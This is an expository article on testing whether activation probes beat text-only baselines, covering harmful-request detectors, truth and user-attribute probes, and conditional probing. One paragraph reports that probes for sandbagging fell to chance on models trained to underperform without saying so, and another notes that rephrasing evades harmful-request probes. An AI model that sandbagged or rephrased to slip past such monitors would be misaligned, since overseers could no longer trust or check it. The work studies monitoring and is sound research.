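Probes that detect harmful requests often have nearly perfect scores. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset combined one collection of harmful requests with one of ordinary instructions or questions. Every probe was more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes classifiers that counted words or short word sequences were 84% to 100% accurate on the same data, with most scores above 95%. The two classes came from different collections by different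 authors, so they differed in phrasing and subject as well as in harmfulness.

The match is even closer for characteristics of users. Chen and colleagues had trained probes in 2024 to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, and took their success as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. One set of probes read the activations after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and another set read them at the end of the user's message. Garg compared both with a classifier that counted words, word pairs and character sequences:

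| Attribute | Most common label | Text only | Probe after asking about the user | Probe at the end of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The first set of probes scores within the margin of error of the word-count baseline, and the second set scores slightly below it, although all eight probes look impressive compared with the majority baseline. The headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so the shares are too unstable to be useful.

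The conversations explain the high floor. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, wrote them while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was meant to show in the text. Some of the cues also belonged to the writer and not to the attribute. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The public data has no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.)

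A statement's truth is usually harder to guess from its words. Garg's text classifier was close to chance on most of the sets of true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark had used to study how language models represent truth. But it was 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger than another, and 97% accurate on statements that one is smaller. Such a classifier can learn that a sentence like "Sixty-one is larger than ninety-two" is probably false because "than ninety" rarely appears in a true one. It can do this using only the typical size of the numbers in each position, without any notion of truth. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on either of these two sets is therefore very weak evidence that a language model represents truth.

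### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and news. Their linear probes read the activations at the last token of a name. Garg's floor for these results uses only counts of two to four characters in the same names, and the scores are R²:

| What the probe predicts | Text only | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share of headroom (7B, 70B) |
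|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Dates of entertainment works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75%, 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21%, 54% |

Spelling alone predicts the locations of world places surprisingly well, presumably because names reflect the local language. For US places, some of the names given to the model also included the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Even so, the probes close most of the gap between the spelling baseline and perfect prediction, so the claim that the models hold coordinates on the scale of a country or the world holds up well.

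The New York City probes do not clearly beat the word-count baseline. The larger model's score of 0.36 is within the baseline's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, since the largest model had the best score. But many of the place names contain boroughs or numbers, and a larger model may just make better use of them. Their own test supports this explanation, because probes trained without any places from a particular borough located that borough's places only slightly better than chance.

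A baseline's score can depend heavily on how the data are split. The text classifier's R² for entertainment was only 0.16, perhaps because Gurnee and Tegmark kept all of each creator's works on the same side of the split. The classifier therefore could not learn from one film that a director worked in the 1970s and apply this to another.

### Taking out the cue words

If the text predicts the label too well, the researcher can change the text. The simplest method is to train a word-count classifier and discard the examples it classifies mainly from a few words. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, for probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o's first examples relied heavily on particular words, so they had it invent situations and then write messages for each one. They then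 filtered out examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" had too much influence on the word-count classifier.

Filtering reduces the cues but doesn't eliminate them. The finished probe still classified a harmless question about leaving through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and its classification changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

Another method keeps the cues but removes their correlation with the label. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. Probes trained on the original data classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. They also relied on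 particular words, misclassifying 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

This is strong evidence about those probes but weaker evidence about the models. The harmless examples in training came from ordinary instruction collections, so the probes had hardly any reason to learn that a harmless request can be phrased like a harmful one. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both classes. For every test, Tsatsos also held out a whole type of safe prompt together with the unsafe prompts that share its vocabulary. A second test used OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. These are the AUROC scores, with the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that the probe flagged:

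| Source of the activations | XSTest | OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.728 | 0.640 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

When trained on better data, the probes clearly outperform the word-count baseline on XSTest. On OR-Bench, their advantage ranges from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama, where the probe's interval overlaps the baseline's. The same probes flag at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they respond in large part to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

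The words that reveal the label may also be outside the text the researcher has in mind. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles as a British or a Chinese academic. A probe on the activations for the generated words identified the nationality with 96.8% accuracy, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of the texts showed no significant differences between the nationalities. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model encodes cultural patterns that do not show up statistically in its writing as a whole.

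However, the instruction to write as a British or Chinese academic was still in the model's context, and the activations at every generated word can draw on it. A text-only classifier given that instruction would presumably make no errors, because the instruction states the nationality. The probe does predict something that the comparison of sentences missed, but it could be doing so from the instruction. A better test would be to run the model on the finished texts without the instructions and train a new probe on those activations.

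*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) measures how much such leftover text can contribute to probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The system prompt or the model's written reasoning often mentions the behaviour, and filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51, about chance, for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. Part of this drop could come from the extra training rather than the missing text.

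### Matching the classes and regressing out the rest

Cues such as length and layout aren't tied to any word, so deleting words won't remove them. Researchers can instead match the classes on these cues before training. In the comparison of human and AI writing, Laubrock had chat messages of very different lengths, so he cut each to its first 25 words and dropped any that were shorter. He also kept each human text and the AI versions based on it on the same side of each train-test split, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a topic. Word counts still succeeded on these texts, which shows that plenty of other cues remained.

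Another option is to subtract the cue from the activations:

1. Describe each text by its nuisance features z, such as its length.
2. On the training data, fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from those features, ĥ = a + Bz.
3. Subtract the prediction to get the residual, r = h − ĥ.
4. Train and test the probe on r.

A linear probe on the residuals can then gain little from any linear trace of z. This works only if the nuisance features vary within each class. If they determine the label, subtracting them also removes the information about the label.

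Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* whether Qwen3-14B has separate representations for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation for some facts). They used 250 questions of each type, but each type came from a different dataset. A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy. When they regressed out the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation came entirely from task format.

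The drop to chance would have happened whatever the model represented, even if it represented deduction perfectly. Each reasoning type has its own dataset, so regressing out the dataset subtracts each type's average activation and leaves all three types with nearly the same average. The best weights for a logistic regression are then all zero. Training starts with zero weights, which give each class a probability of one third. The first update to a class's weights depends on the difference between the sum of the residuals in that class and a third of the sum over all classes. When every class averages zero, both sums are zero and the weights don't change. The loss has no other minimum, so the probe's accuracy stays at chance.

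Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the length. Their other checks are more informative. A probe for the source dataset was also 100% accurate, necessarily, because its labels are the same as the reasoning-type labels under different names. When they kept only the two datasets with four answer options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so the number of options isn't the whole explanation. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of options, but it should be able to reach 67%, because that number identifies every abductive question and leaves a 50% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Data of this kind therefore can't separate reasoning type from source. Answering the original question would require deductive, inductive and abductive problems with the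 same format and vocabulary.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe learns to separate questions the model may have seen from questions it can't have seen. Many datasets use older texts for the first group and newer texts for the second, so a classifier can tell them apart by topic and style without using the model at all. An earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on a dataset split by date, but only 0.540 and 0.519 when both groups came from the same dataset. Even a well-chosen correction for this problem adds noise.

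Braun therefore requires that the text of a question not reveal which group it belongs to. The only exact way to ensure this is to divide one pool of questions at random before training and give the model one half. Other splits are approximate, so Braun also subtracts a correction, estimated from a placebo comparison between groups that differ on the surface about as much as the real groups do. One test on real models gave a p-value of 0.0075. But when Braun repeated the estimate with different random splits, the correction varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation assumed in the test. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun draws no conclusion from the result. Any baseline estimated from a sample is uncertain in the same way, so if a probe beats it by a small margin, the interval for that margin needs to include the uncertainty in both the baseline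 and the probe's accuracy.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Surface cues often belong to a particular dataset. A probe that has learned only those cues should fail on a second dataset that has the same labels but different wording. For a fair comparison, the text-only classifier has to go through the same transfer. Garg did this for the probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on two sizes of Llama-2:

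| Training data | Test data | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger-than and smaller-than statements | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger-than statements | Smaller-than statements | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

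In the first row, the text classifier is at chance because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help predict whether a Spanish word has been translated correctly. The probes are still 97% accurate, so they detect something that true statements about numbers and true statements about translations have in common.

Chance is 0.50 in every row, and a classifier with no useful information would score about that. The last two scores, 0.00 and 0.35, are lower because the text classifier learned cues whose meaning is reversed in the test data. A score of 0.00 requires a very reliable cue. If "than ninety" marks a false statement in the larger-than data, it marks a true one in the smaller-than data, so a classifier that follows this cue is always wrong, and flipping its answers would make it always right. The 0.35 comes from the negated dataset, which repeats each pair of city and country with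 "not" inserted and the label reversed, so the classifier gave the wrong answer for any pair it had memorised.

Reversed cues can mislead probes in the same way. The 13B model's probe scored 0.07 on the smaller-than statements, so it had probably learned whether the first number is larger rather than whether the statement is true. The 70B model's probe scored 0.55, which is barely above chance but would count as 55% of the headroom if measured from a floor of 0.00. When the floor is well below chance, Garg therefore compares scores directly with chance instead of normalising them.

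Training on both number datasets together removes this shortcut, because a cue that predicts one label in half of the examples predicts the other label in the rest. This probably explains why the probe in the first row transferred so well.

On an unbalanced transfer test, a badly placed threshold can make a probe look poor even if it ranks prompts well. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on new collections of harmful requests, and the probes caught between 0% and 43% of them. But these collections contained no harmless requests, and the probes kept the threshold from their training data. Tsatsos found that a threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts catches only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, although the AUROC on OR-Bench was between 0.67 and 0.84. Wang and colleagues' results show that their probes would have failed as filters without adjustment, but without AUROC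 it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the threshold.

The probes of McKenzie and colleagues transferred much better. They were trained on artificial conversations and tested on six other datasets, mostly of human-written text, including medical notes and discussions of mental health. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91. The main comparison was with other language models that judged the same text, some of them fine-tuned on the same artificial data, rather than with word counts. These judges are also text-only baselines, but they are much stronger than word counts because they have already been trained on language. The probes, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, matched judges with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters but did worse than the largest judges.

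### Refusals and wrong answers

When a language model can't answer a question, it may refuse or make something up. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests whether probes can predict which it will do from activations just before the first word of the answer. It compares each probe with the majority baseline and the best of four classifiers based only on the question. The first classifier uses TF-IDF, and the second uses features such as the question's length and any year it mentions. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds a human estimate of difficulty.

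A probe for whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends was 98.2% accurate on Qwen3-1.7B, but text classifiers given only the question reached 94.0% to 95.2%, mainly because nearly all the questions about later events name a year. A probe for whether the answer would be correct was only 2.4 points above the best text classifier, which is within the noise. A probe for whether the model would refuse or invent an answer beat the text classifiers by more, 7.4 points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B.

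For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was just 2.2 points, but this is weak evidence about the model's activations. Llama refused 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, so the text of a question nearly determines whether Llama refuses, and a probe can barely improve on a text classifier. On two other sets of questions, a probe for Llama's refusals beat the best text classifier by 18 points for PopQA and 25 points for TriviaQA.

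When probes predicted whether an answer would be correct, their margin over the text baseline also depended on the model. On PopQA, it was 4.4 points for Qwen and 24.9 for Llama, and on TriviaQA it was 9.6 and 21.3. Leaving out refusals, which count as incorrect, lowered Llama's margins only to 20.8 on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA, which suggests that its probe was not just detecting refusals.

The models also differed in how well their probes transferred between the three datasets. Without retraining, Llama's correctness probes kept an average of 81% of their margin over the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. Qwen's and Gemma's probes fell below that baseline on average. Gemma's probes had beaten Qwen's when trained and tested on the same dataset, so a good score within one dataset was a poor guide to whether a probe had found something general.

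The Qwen probe's score is the best from 29 layers, but the text baseline's is the best from only four classifiers. The paper therefore advises against drawing conclusions from margins within a couple of points of zero.

### What a tie leaves open

When a text classifier matches a probe, the words are enough to explain the score, but the probe can still use more than those words. On the number comparisons, for example, the text classifier was almost perfect, yet probes trained on those statements also judged translations with 97% accuracy, which comparing scores on the number comparisons alone would not have revealed.

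The same caution applies to the user attributes. Garg concludes that Chen and colleagues' accuracies can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user, and can't rule it out either. Settling the question would require conversations in which the user's wording doesn't hint at the attribute. (A different approach, which gives the probe the words and the activations together, can help when the text classifier still makes errors.)

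The source of a probe's score may not matter to someone who only wants a working detector. A probe that detects harmful requests by their phrasing still works as long as real requests are phrased like those in its training data. It also adds little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a language model that judges each conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model, so they suggest using it as a first filter. In one of their tests, a language model judged only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, and the combination worked as well as having a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model judge every case.

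A probe's reliance on surface cues becomes a practical problem when the phrasing changes, particularly if people change it to avoid detection. If a word-count classifier does as well as the probe on the data the detector will be used on, it could replace the probe and would not need the model's activations.

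## Measuring what a representation adds to a baseline

A probe and a word-count classifier can have the same accuracy because they get the same examples right, or because each succeeds on some examples where the other fails. Comparing their scores doesn't show which is true. A more direct test is to train one probe on the words and activations together, and see how much better it does than a probe trained on only the words. A theoretical objection to this test is that activations can't add any information to the text, since the model computes them from it.

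### Why processing can't add information

The objection concerns mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between a label Y and a representation R is the average amount by which knowing R reduces the entropy of Y:

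I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y given R)

By the data processing inequality, no function of the input has more mutual information with the label than the input itself does.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that for language models the two amounts are equal. The proof assumes that a model never produces the same vector for two words in different sentences or positions. This is plausible, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. For a sentence S and BERT, an early language model, this gives

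I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y; S)

so the sentence and the vectors have the same mutual information with the label. Nothing in the proof depends on training, so it also covers a network with random weights, as long as its vectors are all different. Hewitt and colleagues point out that even giving each sentence its own whole number would preserve all the mutual information.

The paper concludes that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the model. It also rejects the common preference for simple probes. Apart from sampling error, the label entropy H(Y) minus a probe's log loss never exceeds the mutual information between the representation and the labels, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate, however complex it is.

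The paper's experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. The researchers trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or fastText vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence. The BERT probes did better in only five languages, although in theory BERT can't do worse, because its vector for a word determines which word it is. In Turkish, the BERT probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, compared with 0.23 for fastText. The paper attributes such results to limited training data and calls for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

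### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that comes close to this. They restrict the predictor to a set V, such as all linear probes, and define

H_V(Y given R) = lowest average of −log₂ P(y) that a predictor in V can reach from R

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given R)

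where P(y) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label, and H_V(Y) is the log loss of the best constant guess. H_V(Y given R) is therefore the log loss, in bits, of the best possible probe of the chosen kind. I_V(R → Y) is the usable information, also called V-information.

The set V must include predictors that ignore their input, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero. This ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors that express their uncertainty about a quantity as a bell curve of a certain fixed width, usable information equals R² times the quantity's variance. So a linear probe's R² is already a measure of usable information.

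Processing can add usable information when the predictor is limited. For example, decrypting a document creates usable information about its topic, although the mutual information stays the same. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. Alain and Bengio's image network also made information easier for linear probes to use, and the probes' error fell from layer to layer.

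Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information. The bound typically halves when the number of examples quadruples, and it is looser for more flexible predictors.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for the limited data a probe learns from, and its version of mutual information doesn't obey the data processing inequality either.

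The answer depends on V, which is a drawback. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, and they say researchers should choose V for reasons outside the theory.

### When subtraction gives the wrong answer

Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the label is "a or b", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The baseline contains only a, and the representation contains only b.

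The label is 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so always guessing 1 is 75% accurate. A probe that receives a is certain of the label when a is 1. When a is 0, the label equals b, so the probe can only guess. Its accuracy is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

and the same calculation applies to b.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 0.811 |
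| a (the baseline) | 75% | 0.5 |
| b (the representation) | 75% | 0.5 |
| a and b | 100% | 0 |

b looks worthless when judged by accuracy. A probe on b is no more accurate than a constant guess, and subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's gives zero.

Measuring in bits solves part of the problem. Knowing b reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.811 to 0.5 bits, so b provides 0.311 bits of usable information. Accuracy did not reflect this because the classes are imbalanced. When b is 0, the probability that the label is 1 falls from 75% to 50%, but that still doesn't make 0 the better guess.

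However, a also provides 0.311 bits, so subtracting one from the other still gives zero. Only a probe with both inputs shows that b adds the remaining 0.5 bits to a. This is more than b provides on its own, because b settles exactly the cases that a leaves open.

All these figures are averages. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the information for a single case can be negative. For example, when a is 1 and b is 0, a probe on b gives the correct label a probability of 50%, compared with 75% for the constant guess, so the information for this case is log₂(0.5/0.75) = −0.585 bits.

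Subtraction would be safe if the representation contained everything in the baseline in a form the probe could use, because a probe on the representation alone would then do as well as a probe on both. With unlimited predictors, this condition holds for BERT and word identity, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* uses it to prove that subtracting and conditioning give the same result. Real probes may be unable to recover the word from a deep layer, which probably partly explains why BERT seemed to do worse than fastText in Turkish.

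### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues turned the last row of the table into a general method. For a baseline B and a representation R, the researcher

1. joins B to a row of zeros as long as R and trains a probe on the result,
2. joins B to R and trains a second probe of the same kind,
3. tests both probes on new examples and subtracts:

gain = score on [B; R] − score on [B; 0]

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length, and the researcher can also train the first probe on B alone. If the score is the negative log loss, the gain estimates the conditional usable information

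I_V(R → Y given B) = H_V(Y given B) − H_V(Y given B and R)

For the two coin flips this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. The true gain is never negative, because the second probe could give R zero weight. An estimate can still fall slightly below zero if the second probe overfits its extra inputs.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, with linear probes. Their baseline was each model's own embedding layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The gain therefore measures what the later layers add by taking context into account. These are the gains for RoBERTa in bits, calculated from their log losses:

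| Property | Layer 4, subtraction | Layer 12, subtraction | Layer 4, conditional | Layer 12, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.076 |

Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's suggests that RoBERTa loses a fifth of its contextual information about parts of speech between layers 4 and 12. Conditional probing puts the loss at only 3%. The deeper layers mostly lose information that the word itself supplies, for example that "the" is always an article. They keep almost all the information that comes from context, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence.

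In ELMo, conditioning reduced the difference in part-of-speech information between the two upper layers from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. For named entities and sentiment, Hewitt and colleagues found that conditioning did not meaningfully change the pattern across layers.

The sentiment row also shows how precise these estimates are. In theory, the conditional gain is at least as large as the subtracted gain, because a probe with B and R can do anything a probe with R alone can. But at layer 4, the conditional gain is 0.090 and the subtracted gain is 0.098. Differences of about 0.01 bits for sentiment therefore don't mean much.

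The results of conditional probing still depend on the kind of probe, so a linear probe has the same problem with Othello's black/white labels as before. When Garg added Othello-GPT's activations to a record of who placed each disc and when, the accuracy of linear probes rose by 18 percentage points for mine/yours labels but didn't rise for black/white labels.

### Ceilings and the two ways to lose headroom

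A conditional gain of 0.3 in R² could be all that the input makes possible or only a small part of it, so the researcher also needs an upper limit. The data processing inequality implies that no probe on a representation can beat the best possible predictor with access to the full input, so that predictor's score can serve as the limit.

For R², Garg defines

floor = 1 − (average variance of Y given the simple facts) / (variance of Y)

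ceiling = 1 − (average variance of Y given the full input) / (variance of Y)

Belinkov describes several earlier ways of estimating such an upper limit, including human performance, the best published result, and a separate model trained directly on the input.

The headroom between floor and ceiling can vanish in two ways. Suppose a network has to infer a hidden quantity Z, and the label is Y = O + cZ, where O is a simple fact. The input gives O exactly, but gives Z only with added noise of variance s². If O and Z are independent, and they and the noise follow bell curves, with a variance of 1 for both O and Z, then

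floor = 1 / (1 + c²)

headroom = c² / [(1 + c²)(1 + s²)]

| | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z matters and the input reveals it (c = 1, s² = 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Z hardly matters (c = 0.1, s² = 0) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The input hardly reveals Z (c = 1, s² = 99) | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

When the target hardly depends on Z, the floor is high and close to the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. A probe could then score 0.99 even if the network never inferred Z. Garg uses the term weak identification for cases where the input hardly reveals Z, which makes the ceiling low and close to the floor. Even a perfect network would then score about 0.5, and a researcher who assumed a ceiling of 1 would wrongly conclude that it had missed half of what it could have represented.

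### A falling score with a steady share

Garg tested these ideas on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which means combining several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², which is larger for smaller studies. The true effect also varies between studies, for example because their patients differ, and this variation has a variance of τ². The correct weight for a study is

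wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The transformer receives the estimates and sampling variances of 32 studies and has to predict the overall effect. It never receives τ², so it has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates are scattered.

Garg probed the network for the logarithm of the total weight. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also uses the estimates. Because Garg wrote the program that generates the data, both could be calculated exactly. Garg then tested the trained network on noisier studies, in which sampling accounted for a median of 71% of a study's variance instead of 31%. These are the results for the largest network:

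| R² for the total weight | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third on unfamiliar data, mainly because of weak identification rather than a failure of the representation. The ceiling fell even more, and its fall accounts for about four-fifths of the lost headroom. The probe's share of the headroom stayed about the same, since the rise from 78% to 82% is within the variation between training runs. A probe for τ² itself gave a similar result. Its R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, while its share of the headroom went from 84% to 85%.

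Conditional probing without a ceiling would have been misleading here. With linear probes, adding the activations to the sampling variances raised R² by 0.58 on the original data but by only 0.31 on the noisier data. The largest gain possible for a linear predictor also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the activations provided about 95% of the possible gain in both cases.

Garg concludes that the data lost information and the representation did not degrade. That is a fair reading of the probe results, but it doesn't mean the network predicted well on the noisier data. Its squared prediction error became 12 times as large. Compared with the error of an ideal predictor that knows τ², it went from 3% higher to about twice as large. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since τ² is harder to infer from noisier studies. Garg didn't calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ², so it is unclear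 how much of the increase was avoidable.

### Similar shares from very different scores

The same method works on real data, although the floor and ceiling must be estimated. Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene that a machine detects in each cell. These counts vary partly because of technical noise, which is greater when the machine reads fewer molecules from a cell (a lower sequencing depth), and partly because the gene is more active in some cells than in others. This biological variation corresponds to τ² in the meta-analysis.

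Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on such data, for a gene's "effective precision", which depends on both sources of variation. The floor's predictor uses only the sequencing depths, and the ceiling's predictor also uses the counts. Nobody knows the true biological variation, so Garg estimated it from a random half of the cells. Garg took all the inputs from the other half, because otherwise the ceiling's predictor could have recalculated the estimate used in the label.

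| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |
| Simulated genes | −0.02 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 70% |

The probe scores 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, but it covers just over half of the headroom on both. An R² of 0.60 on the simulated genes is the best result in the table relative to the headroom, but on the 10k human dataset the same score would be no evidence that scGPT represents biological variation, because the sequencing depths alone reach 0.60.

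Garg concludes that scGPT encodes this variation only partially. The true shares could be somewhat higher, because Garg compressed scGPT's vectors to 64 dimensions for the probes, which may have removed useful information, while the floors and ceilings used all of their features.

The share of headroom also inherits the problem with subtraction. In the two-bit example, the floor is 75%, the ceiling is 100% and the probe on b scores 75%, so b's share is zero even though b provides everything that a lacks. Garg therefore defines a conditional version for a representation R and simple facts O:

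conditional share = (score on [O; R] − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This gives 100% for b. With ideal predictors, the ordinary share can understate what a representation adds but never overstate it. The two versions differed by at most 0.02 in the meta-analysis. Garg reports only the ordinary share for scGPT. If scGPT's vectors have lost some information about sequencing depth, that loss could account for part of the missing headroom. This is most likely in the 10k human dataset, because depth alone predicts so much there.

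### Errors in the floor and the ceiling

Estimated ceilings, like estimated floors, are usually too low, because a better predictor might get more out of the same information. These errors don't cancel out, since both raise the share of a probe that scores between the floor and the ceiling. On the 10k human data, for instance, a better predictor that raised the floor from 0.60 to 0.70 would lower scGPT's share from 57% to

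(0.81 − 0.70) / (0.97 − 0.70) = 41%

The meta-analysis shows how much a low estimate of the ceiling can inflate a probe's relative score. A linear predictor given the full input reaches an R² of only 0.63, while the exact ceiling is 0.82. A linear probe on the activations reaches 0.60, which is 95% of the linear ceiling but only 73% of the exact one.

A linear probe on a network's activations can exceed a ceiling set by a linear predictor on the input, because the network can turn a nonlinear pattern in the input into a linear one in its activations. Computation creates usable information in this way. The ceiling should therefore come from the strongest predictors available, even if the probe is linear. Garg chose among linear models, neural networks and boosted trees, and the estimates were close to the exact values in the two simulations where those values are known.

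A probe can also exceed the ceiling if the representation draws on information outside the declared input. Garg applied the method to recordings from an animal's brain after a small push to its arm, treating the arm's earlier state and the commanded push as the full input. The animal's nervous system also receives unmeasured signals, so a probe on its brain activity could in principle exceed the ceiling calculated from those two inputs.

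When the headroom is small, small errors in the scores produce large errors in the share. In another test, Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a model for tabular data, to predict the gap between two energy levels in a molecule, and then probed for each level separately. For one level, the headroom was 0.19. The floor, the ceiling and the probe score each had a standard deviation of less than 0.02 over five runs, but the share had a standard deviation of 0.09. For the user attributes in Llama-2-Chat, where the headroom was even smaller, the shares ranged from −117% to 27%.

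### Which baseline to condition on

Exact floors and ceilings still depend on what the researcher puts in the baseline, and so do the results of conditional probing. Hewitt and colleagues condition on the model's own embedding layer, whose vectors already reflect what the model learned in training, for example that "Paris" and "London" are similar words. The gain therefore counts only what the later layers add. If they conditioned on plain word counts instead, the gain would also include what the embedding layer learned. Word counts suit a researcher who wants to know what training contributed, while the embedding layer suits one who wants to know what context contributes.

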